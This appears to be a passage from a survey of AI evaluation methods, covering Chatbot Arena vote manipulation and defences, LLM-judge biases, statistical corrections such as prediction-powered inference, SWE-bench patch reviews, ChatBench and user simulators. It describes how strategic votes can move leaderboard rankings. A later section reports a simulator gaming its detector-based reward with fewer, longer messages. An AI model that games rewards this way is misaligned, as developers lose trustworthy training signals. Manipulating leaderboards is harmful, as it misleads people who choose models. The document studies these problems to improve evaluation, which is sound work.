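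Of the Chatbot Arena prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. Visitors can ask anything, but many ask the same things, so an interactive test, like a static benchmark, can include questions that developers have already seen.

### Vote manipulation

Hiding the models' names protects the ranking only if voters can't guess them. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that an attacker could tell with more than 95% accuracy which model wrote an answer, and so consistently vote for or against a chosen model. The researchers worked with the site's developers on defences that, by their analysis, make such an attack much more expensive.

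Fleisig and colleagues examined several kinds of manipulation using about 100,000 votes the site had released. Adding up to 10,000 strategic votes raised some models by as many as 20 places. Some of these votes were on contests without the favoured model, which can help it because a model also moves up when its nearest rivals lose.

Two other methods of manipulating the rankings don't require dishonest votes. Someone can submit many prompts in an area where a model is unusually strong and choose the better answer each time. One model rose from 33rd to 18th after the researchers added contests in a single language. A company could also enter copies of a model that its own product beats more easily than rival products do. Each method moved models by up to 15 places. Together they moved one model by 45 places, though only nine of the 55 models in the data gained more than ten this way.

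These figures show what attackers could do under favourable conditions. The main results assume that attackers know which models they are voting on, and Fleisig and colleagues didn't try to move the live rankings. The number of votes needed also grows roughly in proportion to the total votes on a leaderboard. Moving a model two or three places took under 2% of the votes in their data, or up to 2,000 votes. On the main text leaderboard, which has over five million votes, the same share would be up to 100,000. Smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, are easier to manipulate.

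One proposed defence gives more weight to wins by models that do well overall, so adding weak copies has less effect. It reduced the largest gain from added models from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. A site can counter skewed prompts by grouping similar ones and giving each group the same weight.

Arena also has its own filters, and it strengthened two of them in July 2025. One discards most copies of very common prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. The other discards conversations in which a visitor tried to find out a model's identity, which account for under 4%. Since September 2025, the site has also removed votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. Such a filter is more likely to catch one person voting thousands of times than a large group whose members each cast a few strategic votes.

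### Changes to the rules

Singh and colleagues made five main recommendations. Arena has adopted one in full, judging by its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation from Singh and colleagues | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant, with no withdrawals | Developers receive the scores of unreleased models privately and may withdraw a model |
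| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several variants if the site has capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Arena may retire a model that is no longer public, has a newer version, or has cheaper and better rivals |
| Choose the pairs whose results are most uncertain | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments; the rating formula reweights the votes |
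| List all retired models | A public list records every model retired from comparisons |

Arena has dealt more directly with lucky scores. In its 2025 reply, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Since September 2025, the site has marked the score of any model that went through anonymous testing as "preliminary" until enough people have voted after its release. The label warns readers that luck may have raised the score, but it disappears once the votes arrive, even if the developer chose the variant for its appeal to voters.

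The rules also address what happened with Llama 4. A developer that wants a score published before the official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), in its April version, let developers choose a system prompt (standing instructions that the visitor doesn't see) when the site tested a public model. The current version omits that provision.

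Since July 2026, Arena has been able to score a new model before anyone votes on it. Its AutoEval service uses a model trained on millions of past votes to choose between answers as a person would, and this model predicts votes better than general-purpose LLM judges do. Human votes replace the automated score as they come in. In a test on models released after AutoEval was trained, the correlation between the automated and human rankings was above 0.98. AutoEval picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when they were over 10 points apart, but many pairs at the top of the leaderboard are closer than that. Because AutoEval learns from visitors' votes, it can also learn their tendency to favor a pleasing style.

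## Correcting automated scores with a small sample of human judgements

Arena could train AutoEval on millions of votes, but developers without such data usually use a general-purpose language model as the judge. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic case for this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 two-part questions, called MT-Bench, in categories such as writing, maths and role play. One is to write a travel post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. There is no answer key for a task like this, so 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models, and GPT-4 judged the same answers.

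GPT-4 chose the same answer as a person in 85% of comparisons, while two people chose the same answer in 81%. Both figures leave out the roughly one-third of comparisons in which someone called a tie or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. Including them lowers the figures to 66% and 63%.

A judge that agrees with people more often than they agree with each other is not necessarily a better judge than they are. If nine people in ten prefer answer A, two people picked at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a judge that always picks A will agree with 90% of people. The results do suggest that replacing one rater with GPT-4 changed the verdicts no more than replacing that rater with another person. But agreement fell to about 70% when the two models being compared were closely matched, which is when developers most need a reliable judge.

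In 2024 Tianle Li, Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues extended the idea with Arena-Hard, the set of Arena prompts that Singh and colleagues later used to test their Cohere models. An LLM judge compares the answers, so developers can estimate visitors' preferences without waiting for votes.

### Biases and agreement

Zheng and colleagues also tested for position bias by showing each judge two similar answers and then swapping their order. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. When a verdict changed, it was usually because the judge chose whichever answer came first. To test for length bias, they took 23 answers containing a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list, which made the answers longer but no more informative. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 cases, while GPT-4 did so in two.

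The evidence that judges favour their own outputs was weaker. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one about 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to maths questions in 14 of 20 trials, including some to problems it could solve. When it first solved each problem separately and used its solution as a reference, it accepted wrong answers in only three.

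Position bias is the easiest to deal with, since a developer can run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts match. Length bias is harder because a longer answer is sometimes better. The models of 2023 are out of date, but *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) still lists order, length and self-preference among the known problems of LLM judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds sensitivity to the wording of the judge's instructions.

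How well recent AI judges agree with people depends on what they have to judge. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether comments by two reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, and it matched the human verdict on 152 of 164 pairs, or 93%. *Research-Oriented Human-Centric Evaluation for Foundation Models* (Guo, Ji and colleagues, 2025) set a more difficult task. Over 604 sessions, 82 participants worked on research problems with a chatbot for up to 20 minutes at a time and then rated it on nine qualities. Ten language models read the session records and predicted whether each rating was low, medium or high. The best, GPT-5.2, was right 51.5% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. It is hard to say how much of the shortfall is due to the models without knowing how well a second person could have predicted the ratings from the same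 records.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that even high agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and uses its answers as the key. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The judge marks every improvement on its own answers as a mistake, so it gives A 95 points and B 85.

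An automated judge that agrees with humans 85% of the time can still bias a model's score by up to 15 points in either direction, so it could rank two models nearly 30 points apart in the wrong order. But Dorner and colleagues found that a judge with only 60% accuracy ranked models almost perfectly when its errors were random. The danger is errors that favour some models over others, and developers need some human judgements to measure those.

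### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine many automated scores with a few human ones. The judge scores all N cases, and people also score a random sample of n. The corrected score is the judge's average on all the cases plus the average difference between people and the judge on the sample:

corrected score = (1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (y − f)

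Here f is the automated score and y the human one, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The first sum runs over all N cases and the second over the n cases that people scored. If the judge is too lenient, the second term is negative and lowers the estimate. Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation, which they call the difference estimator.

When N is much larger than n, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

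Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

The variance from human scores alone would be Var(y)/n. With thousands of automated scores, the first term is tiny, so the method helps if y − f varies less than y. This happens when the judge is usually right. For numerical grades, it also happens when the judge is always wrong by about the same amount, because the correction removes a constant error.

The human sample has to be random. If a company asked people to review only conversations that had led to complaints, the reviewers would probably see unusually many failures that the judge had missed, and the correction would lower the score too much. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must be independent of the data used for the correction. If a team rewrites the judge's instructions until the judge agrees with people on 200 conversations, the team can't then use those 200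 to estimate the judge's errors on the rest.

Under these conditions, the judge doesn't have to be good. A poor judge makes the corrected score less precise, but doesn't bias it.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 customer-service conversations. People then review 200 of them, chosen at random.

| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 132 | 24 | 156 |
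| Judge fails | 4 | 40 | 44 |
| Total | 136 | 64 | 200 |

The judge passed 20 more conversations than people did, or 10% of the sample. The corrected pass rate is therefore 80% − 10%, or 70%.

The human and judge verdicts differed on 28 of the 200 conversations, so the average of (y − f)² is 0.14. Subtracting 0.01, the square of the average difference, gives a variance of 0.13. The standard error is then √(0.16/10,000 + 0.13/200), or 2.6 percentage points. The human verdicts alone would give an estimate of 68% with a standard error of √(0.68 × 0.32/200), or 3.3 points. Reaching 2.6 points without the judge would take about 327 human verdicts, so using the judge saves the company about 127 reviews.

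The corrected rate is higher than 68% because the sample happened to be slightly harder than the full set. The judge passed 78% of the sample but 80% of all the conversations, which suggests that people would also have passed a slightly higher share of the full set. The formula adds the whole two-point difference, which is probably too much because the judge's verdicts only roughly predict people's.

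*PPI++* (2023) introduced a version that weights the judge's scores by how useful they are:

tuned score = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all cases − judge's average on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value here is about three quarters. People pass 84.6% of the conversations that the judge passes and 9.1% of those it fails, so each extra pass from the judge predicts about 0.76 of an extra human pass. The tuned estimate is 69.5%, with a standard error of 2.5 points. Applying the two human pass rates to the full set gives the same answer, since 0.8 × 84.6% + 0.2 × 9.1% = 69.5%.

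With the ideal λ, the tuned score is never less precise than the human verdicts alone, but developers have to estimate λ, and a small sample may give a poor value. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for scores that follow a bell curve, tuning with an estimated λ does more harm than good unless the correlation between the judge and people is at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human scores. This threshold is 0.24 with 20 human scores and 0.07 with 200. Pass-or-fail verdicts don't follow a bell curve, but the correlation of 0.67 in the example is well above both values.

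### Correcting by sensitivity and specificity

An older method treats the judge like a medical test. Its sensitivity is the share of good conversations that it passes, here 132 of 136, or 97.1%. Its specificity is the share of bad conversations that it fails, here 40 of 64, or 62.5%. If the true pass rate is θ, the judge will pass

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

of all the conversations. Solving for θ gives

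θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.80 + 0.625 − 1)/(0.971 + 0.625 − 1), or about 71%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

| Method | Estimated pass rate | Standard error | Equivalent number of human verdicts |
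|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 80% | 0.4 points | None, because the score is biased |
| People alone | 68% | 3.3 points | 200 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 70% | 2.6 points | 327 |
| Tuned version | 69.5% | 2.5 points | 358 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 71% | 3.5 points | 182 |

The last method is slightly less precise here than ignoring the judge, according to Lee, Zeng and colleagues' variance formula. The specificity estimate comes from only 64 conversations, and dividing by 0.596 magnifies its error. If the judge were close to guessing, the divisor would be near zero and the result almost useless. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference always has the smaller variance in large samples.

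The older method is more useful when the sample and the full set have different pass rates. Suppose the company releases a worse agent that succeeds in only 40% of conversations. A judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would pass about 61% of them. Subtracting the same 10 points as before would give 51%, but the older method would correctly return 40%. For this reason, Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer it when the human sample doesn't match the test set.

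That advantage depends on the judge recognising the new agent's successes and failures as accurately as it did the previous agent's. If the new agent expressed its mistakes more confidently, for instance, the judge might miss more of them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* makes a similar assumption when it applies GPT-5.4's sensitivity of 87.1% and specificity of 96.8%, estimated from 164 pairs, to 65,704 pairs. Collecting a small sample of human judgements for each new system is safer than reusing the correction from the previous one.

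The method can also fail completely when a judge reports no defects, because the formula then gives zero or a negative number, however many defects people have found. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge reported no defects in a batch of conversations with AI agents that carry out transactions, but human reviewers confirmed 23. With a random human sample, prediction-powered inference would have returned the defect rate people found in that sample, because a judge that gives the same verdict every time doesn't affect the estimate.

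### A limit on how many human labels a judge can save

More automated scores can't make up for a judge that is only loosely related to people's verdicts. If ρ is the correlation between the two, n human labels (verdicts on individual cases) are worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels, even with unlimited automated scores. In the example, ρ² is 0.45, so the 200 labels could never be worth more than about 364. The tuned version already reaches 358 with 10,000 conversations, and another million would hardly improve the result. Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method can do better with pass-or-fail verdicts and random samples.

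They also proved that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the human verdicts at least half the time but no more often than the tested model succeeds. In that case, using the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

Suppose a strong model gives 900 right answers out of 1,000, and the judge makes 100 mistakes in marking them. At best, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers along with 100 right ones. Then ρ² is 4/9, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. At worst, the judge accepts all 1,000 answers. It still agrees with people 90% of the time, but its verdicts don't help identify the wrong answers, so the human labels are worth no more than they would be without it.

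The same number of judge mistakes matters less when the tested model is weaker, because a strong model makes few errors and the judge's mistakes easily outnumber or hide them. If the model got 500 answers right and the judge's 100 mistakes were evenly split between right and wrong answers, each human label would be worth about 2.8 labels used without the judge.

The limit therefore matters most for new models that may be better than any available judge. Human labels are also most expensive for these models, because checking difficult answers takes experts. Using the new model as its own judge doesn't solve the problem, because a model whose multiple-choice answers were marked against its own answers would get full marks.

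In practice, the savings are often smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible savings on MMLU and MT-Bench. Combined with a model judge's scores, each human label was worth fewer than two labels used alone, except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Labels were worth more when the judge gave a probability instead of a yes or no, but each was still worth fewer than two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

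However, the proof's ceiling of two rises when judging is much easier than the task, as it may be when the judge has a worked solution to compare with the answer. The ceiling is four if the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the tested model. The customer-service judge made mistakes in 14% of cases and the agent failed in about 30%, so the ceiling was above four. Each label was still worth only 1.8, because the judge accepted so many bad conversations.

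Developers can also choose which cases people review instead of sampling them all with equal probability. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes a way to do this when comparing an updated model with the previous version. Where the two versions agree, the difference between them is zero, so no one needs to check those cases. If they disagree in a tenth of cases, the comparison needs roughly a tenth as many labels. An LLM judge can direct people to the most suspicious disagreements, as long as every disagreement has some chance of being reviewed. Developers still have to run both versions on every case. The method is also likely to save less labelling in open conversation, where two versions rarely give identical replies.

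### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewers

Automated code tests lack LLM judges' bias toward long answers, but their results can still differ from the judgements of people who would use the code. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An AI agent writes a code change for each problem, and the change passes if it satisfies a set of automated tests.

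METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares these results with the decisions of maintainers, who control what goes into a project's code. METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models. The models were released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

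The maintainers would have rejected many changes that passed the tests. The average pass rate was 34.9 percentage points higher with the tests than with the maintainers. Some of the rejected changes broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the problem. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards, which the tests don't check.

Maintainers are also inconsistent, so METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. The average gap then fell to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Even after this adjustment, METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests.

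The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. With only 47 changes, the true figure could be from about 54% to 80%, so the adjusted gap could be roughly 16 to 29 points. The gap is large at either end of that range, but its size depends heavily on how strict these four maintainers were.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failed changes covering 27 problems, and they found a valid solution to only one problem. However, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that also works. A correction based on a random sample of passes and failures would account for both solutions that wrongly passed and solutions that wrongly failed.

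The review shows that the tests overstate how useful a model's first attempt is. It doesn't show that the models can't write acceptable code, since they had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments as a human developer would. METR suspects that better instructions would solve many of the quality problems. Newer models may also do better, so subtracting 24 points from their scores isn't a reliable correction.

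### Faults that the correction can't remove

All these methods treat the human verdict as the truth. Lee, Zeng and colleagues, for example, assume that people don't disagree or that they settle disagreements by a fixed rule. A fixed rule, such as a majority vote, makes the verdicts more consistent, but the majority can still be wrong.

Suppose the reviewers in the customer-service example are impressed by confident language and wrongly pass five of every hundred conversations. The true pass rate is then about 65%, but the corrected score is still 70%. If the company pays for 2,000 reviews instead of 200, the standard error falls below one point, but the estimate is still about five points too high, and the narrower interval makes it look more trustworthy.

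The bias may also differ between systems. For example, reviewers may mark down replies that sound artificial, much as Garcia and colleagues' participants agreed less with arguments they attributed to an AI. Comparing the judge with these reviewers can't reveal the problem, because a judge that has the same bias will appear more accurate.

METR adjusted for a fault of this kind by using evidence from outside the review. The projects had already accepted the 47 human-written changes, so METR could see that its maintainers judged them more strictly than the projects originally had. A company could similarly include a few conversations with known outcomes among those it gives to reviewers.

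Reviewers who only read transcripts may also miss what happened to the user. Instructions can look clear in the transcript even though the customer misunderstood them and gave up after the conversation ended. A reviewer and an LLM judge would probably both pass that conversation, so the correction would detect no error.

Guo and colleagues attribute the poor predictions in their study partly to this difference, since language models that read a record afterwards did not experience the interaction or the time it took. Their results only partly fit that explanation. GPT-5.2 was most accurate at predicting ratings of how quickly the chatbot had responded, which a text record reveals poorly, and least accurate at predicting ratings of how reliable the information was. Still, users' ratings reflect something that the models couldn't recover from the text.

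The company could instead ask a random sample of customers a week later whether their problem had been solved, and use their answers in the same formula in place of the reviewers' verdicts. This would measure something closer to what the company wants to know. But many customers wouldn't reply, and if those with unsolved problems were more likely to answer, the sample would no longer be random.

Better grading also can't fix unrealistic conversations. If a user simulator played the customer in all 10,000 conversations, human reviewers could correct the judge's mistakes, but the result would still be a success rate with simulated customers.

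## ChatBench: turning benchmark questions into conversations

Chang and colleagues built ChatBench to measure how much it matters who is talking to the chatbot, a factor that better grading doesn't change. They took 396 questions from the MMLU benchmark and measured how often a model answered each one correctly by itself, how often people did on their own, and how often people did after chatting with the model.

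ChatBench builds on a smaller 2022 study by Lee and colleagues, in which 342 crowd workers had a model's help on half of their questions. The models' ranking changed when they helped people, on US foreign policy as well as on nutrition. Jumbo did worst alone and Davinci best, yet people scored higher with Jumbo's help than with Davinci's. But the study had only six questions per subject, so one or two odd ones could have caused a reversal, whereas ChatBench has 13 times as many questions.

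### The study

The questions cover elementary, high school and college maths, conceptual physics, and moral scenarios, which ask whether someone in a short story did something clearly wrong. The models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. The accuracy figures are therefore out of date, but the reasons a model's score differs from its users' score are of more lasting interest.

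The main study had 650 participants, each randomly assigned to one model. They answered three questions alone and nine with the chatbot. Some had to try each of the nine themselves before using the chatbot (answer-first), while others could use it immediately (direct-to-AI). The answer-first condition shows how the chatbot changes each person's answer, but trying a question first may also change how people use the chatbot. The published total of 7,336 conversations includes those from two pilot studies, which Chang and colleagues left out of their main analysis.

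### One question through both procedures

One of the elementary questions asks which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 does not round to 500 to the nearest hundred. The answer is 559, option D, which rounds to 600.

Benchmarks often use a letter-only procedure, in which a program instructs the model to answer with a single letter, shows it five solved examples from the same subject, and then sends the question and its four options. The reply is correct if it matches the answer key. Chang and colleagues also used a free-text procedure, in which the program sends only the question and options, and the model can work through the problem in its own way. GPT-4o reads the reply and extracts the final answer without seeing the answer key. Because a model's replies vary, the researchers ran each procedure 50 times per question and scored the share of correct answers.

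A participant sees the same question, reports their confidence, and types a message to the chatbot. Suppose one participant asks which numbers round to 500. The chatbot correctly replies that everything from 450 to 549 does, but the participant still has to check the four options. Another participant overlooks the "not" and asks which of the four numbers rounds to 500. The chatbot correctly lists 458, 463 and 547, and the participant chooses 458. User-AI accuracy counts only the participant's final choice, so a correct reply can still lead to a wrong answer.

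### How far the benchmark scores were off

Across the ten combinations of model and subject, letter-only scores differed from user-AI accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points, and free-text scores differed by an average of 10. The table gives the results for people who could use the chatbot immediately.

| Subject | GPT-4o: letter-only | GPT-4o: free-text | People with GPT-4o | Llama: letter-only | Llama: free-text | People with Llama |
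|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 74% | 99% | 92% | 43% | 88% | 86% |
| High school maths | 49% | 85% | 70% | 30% | 64% | 62% |
| College maths | 44% | 73% | 52% | 30% | 41% | 46% |
| Conceptual physics | 96% | 97% | 84% | 57% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral scenarios | 80% | 72% | 79% | 31% | 49% | 72% |

About half of the 21-point error therefore came from making the models answer without showing their work and had little to do with users. This restriction cut Llama's score in elementary maths from 88% to 43%. According to Chang and colleagues, the 2022 study also used letter-only scores, so part of the disagreement it found between models alone and models with users may have the same cause.

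The remaining error depends on the model. In maths and physics, people using GPT-4o scored 7 to 21 points lower than GPT-4o alone. People using Llama did about as well as Llama alone, except on moral scenarios, where they scored 23 points higher. But people in the Llama group who answered moral questions without help got 79% right, so Llama probably contributed little to that result.

On free-text scores, GPT-4o was 25 points ahead of Llama. With users, its lead shrank to 9 points in the direct-to-AI condition and 5 in answer-first. The 9-point lead has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance can't explain the drop from 25. The moral questions don't explain it either, because the lead also shrinks from 25 points to 9 in the other four subjects. A company that relied on free-text scores to choose between a large model and a small one that runs on a phone could greatly overestimate what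 its customers would gain from the large one.

Free-text scores were also poor at predicting which questions people would get right. The correlation between free-text and user-AI accuracy on individual questions was 0.45 in the direct-to-AI condition and 0.46 in answer-first. Random error from the limited number of participants per question lowers these correlations. To measure this effect, Chang and colleagues simulated participants whose chance of success on each question equalled the model's free-text accuracy. With as many answers per question as in the real study, the correlation was still between 0.88 and 0.94, so most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation reflects real differences between asking a model directly and having people use it.

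### What happened in the conversations

A conversation mirrors the benchmark if the user restates the question almost exactly, the model answers it, and the user submits that answer. Only 34% of conversations met all three conditions. This figure is approximate because GPT-4o classified the conversations, and it depends on the study's design, which prevented participants from copying and pasting the question. Chang and colleagues reasoned that people with a question of their own usually have no text to copy. This is true of many everyday questions, but a student with a worksheet could paste the whole problem.

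To see how users introduced errors, Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a model had answered correctly in all 50 free-text attempts. More than 300 conversations with GPT-4o about these questions still ended in a wrong answer. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in 36% of them, so those users either didn't recognise or didn't trust it. It had given a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. In 69% of these failed conversations, the user's first real message was not a close restatement of the question. Often it was a related but ambiguous question that left out something essential, as in the marble example.

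Users also corrected the models. Some users correctly answered questions that a model had got wrong in more than 90% of its free-text attempts. In nearly half of those successful conversations, the model gave the correct answer, which suggests that the user's wording or follow-up questions had helped. In others, the user rejected the model's wrong answer. Users did this more often with Llama, which made more mistakes to catch, and this partly explains why the gap between the models narrowed.

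Overall, the chatbots helped. In the answer-first condition, 54% of people's wrong answers became right after they used the chatbot, and 10% of their right answers became wrong.

### Training a simulated user

Repeating the study for every new model would be expensive, so Chang and colleagues used the conversations to train a user simulator. The simulator receives a benchmark question and writes a first message to the chatbot. After each reply, it either writes another message or chooses an answer.

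They made the training examples by cutting up real conversations. A conversation with three user messages gives four examples, one for each message and one for the participant's final choice. From each example, the simulator learns to produce what the person did next, given the conversation so far. The examples include people's mistakes. Before training, the simulator couldn't reproduce these mistakes and predicted perfect accuracy on far too many questions.

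The simulator was a version of GPT-4o trained on 8,538 examples from 237 questions. Chang and colleagues then ran ten simulated conversations for each of the other 159 questions and compared the results with those of real users, keeping only questions that at least five people had answered.

| Method | Correlation with people using GPT-4o | Average error | Correlation with people using Llama | Average error |
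|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter-only, no user | 0.30 | 31 points | 0.21 | 40 points |
| Free-text, no user | 0.49 | 20 points | 0.61 | 20 points |
| Simulator before training | 0.41 | 19 points | 0.39 | 23 points |
| Simulator after training | 0.63 | 15 points | 0.65 | 17 points |

Training improved the simulator considerably, but the free-text method is a tougher comparison than the untrained simulator. It uses no simulated user or human conversations, yet its correlations were already 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Llama. The trained simulator's correlations were higher by 0.14 for GPT-4o and only 0.04 for Llama. With 124 Llama questions, a correlation of 0.65 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.53 to 0.74, so the Llama gain could easily be chance. The trained simulator did reduce the average error for both models. The untrained simulator had lower correlations than the free-text method,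 so telling a model to act like a user without training it can be worse than not simulating a user.

The simulator was tested on new questions, but with the same two chatbots, GPT-4o and Llama, whose conversations it had learned from. The experiment therefore can't show how well it would predict people's results with a new model, which is the main reason to want a simulator. The simulator's subject matter is also narrow. According to its model card, Microsoft's *chatbench-mistral-7b*, a smaller simulator trained on the same data, is recommended for multiple-choice questions and not for open-ended conversation.

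### Where simulated users have held up

Simulators have had some success at rating assistants. *SimulatorArena* (2025) used 909 conversations in which people received maths tutoring from an AI assistant or wrote documents with one. Some simulators had a profile of a real user, including the person's background and writing style. Ratings based on these simulators had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with human ratings in both tasks, where 1 means an identical order. That is good enough to compare assistants roughly, but not to separate two that are nearly equal.

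Simulators can also help train assistants, provided the simulators are themselves trained on data from real people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one assistant with different simulators and had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained with a model playing a user won 51% of comparisons with the original assistant, so the training made no detectable difference. The copy trained with a simulator built from real users' messages won 58% against the original and 57% against the other copy.

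In a separate automated test, the advantage of training on real messages was largest for creative writing and not significant for maths or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in maths and coding depends mostly on solving the problem, whereas a writing assistant has to work out what the user wants over several turns. Using a larger model to simulate the user produced a better assistant only if that model had learned from real messages.

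### Where they fail

In the airline and shop study by Zhou and colleagues, most general-purpose simulators were easier customers than people and inflated the agent's success rate. Of the messages people wrote, 29% were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's. With four models trained specially to imitate users or human conversation, the agent succeeded less often than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following complicated instructions, not to more realistic behaviour.

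An example in *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) shows why developers wanted such specialised models. When GPT-4o plays a user with a coding problem, it describes the problem simply and directly, and the assistant solves it. When UserLM-8b, which learned from real users' messages, paraphrases the same problem correctly, the assistant fails. A developer who tested only with GPT-4o would miss that weakness. But in an example from *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026), UserLM-8b ends the conversation before stating all its requirements, so the assistant can't meet the missing ones. Real users leave things out too, so a fair simulator has to omit about as much as they do.

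Gul and colleagues trained a successor, UserLM-2.0, to both state its requirements and sound human. Part of its reward came from fooling a detector that tried to tell its messages from real ones. With a fixed detector, the simulator learned to game the reward within 75 training steps by writing fewer, much longer messages, so the team retrained the detector every 25 steps. They counted a conversation as valid if it covered at least 80% of the requirements, ended properly, had no basic faults such as repeated messages, and fooled at least one of three detectors. By this standard, 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator.

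Sounding human doesn't guarantee realistic results either. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) compared several simulators with 483 human conversations from the airline and shop study. One method, PPol, gives the simulator a persona designed to make it more realistic. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite playing the user, PPol made the messages more natural on both measures, but the agent's success rate differed from its rate with people by 34 points, compared with 21 points when the same model had no persona. Their own method reduced the difference to 12 points. They tested only one agent, so they couldn't check whether more accurate success rates also lead to a more accurate ranking of agents.

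An average can also hide errors that cancel out. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people in four countries carried out 18 online shopping tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o. The agent had attempted each task five times with a simulated user, with success rates ranging from 0% to 100%. With participants in the United States, it succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, but only 39% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%.

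The underestimate on the hardest tasks is probably exaggerated. A task with a true success rate of 30% has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row (0.7⁵), so some tasks may be in that group by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the overestimate on the middling tasks. The average success rate across all the shopping tasks was about 68% in simulation, so tasks chosen for scoring 60% would tend to do slightly better on another set of runs.

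The errors also differed between groups of users. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Averaged across difficulty levels, the gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A developer relying on the simulator would not have seen this disparity. The results also depended on which model played the user. On the full set of shopping tasks, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated user raised the same agent's success rate from 67% to 75.9%.

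These studies of agents mostly concern customer service, and results may differ elsewhere. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared simulated conversations with about 1,000 real ones from 16 kinds of chatbot use. Simulators generally failed to reproduce the communication problems that real users cause, but their performance varied by use. A simulator that has been checked in one field therefore needs to be checked again before developers use it in another.

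Checks on user simulators can miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten faults into a simulator, such as approving broken work, forgetting the user's requirements or favouring one agent. They applied four published methods for judging simulators. None detected more than six of the faults, and one detected none. All four missed the favouritism, even though it changed the agents' scores and ranks.

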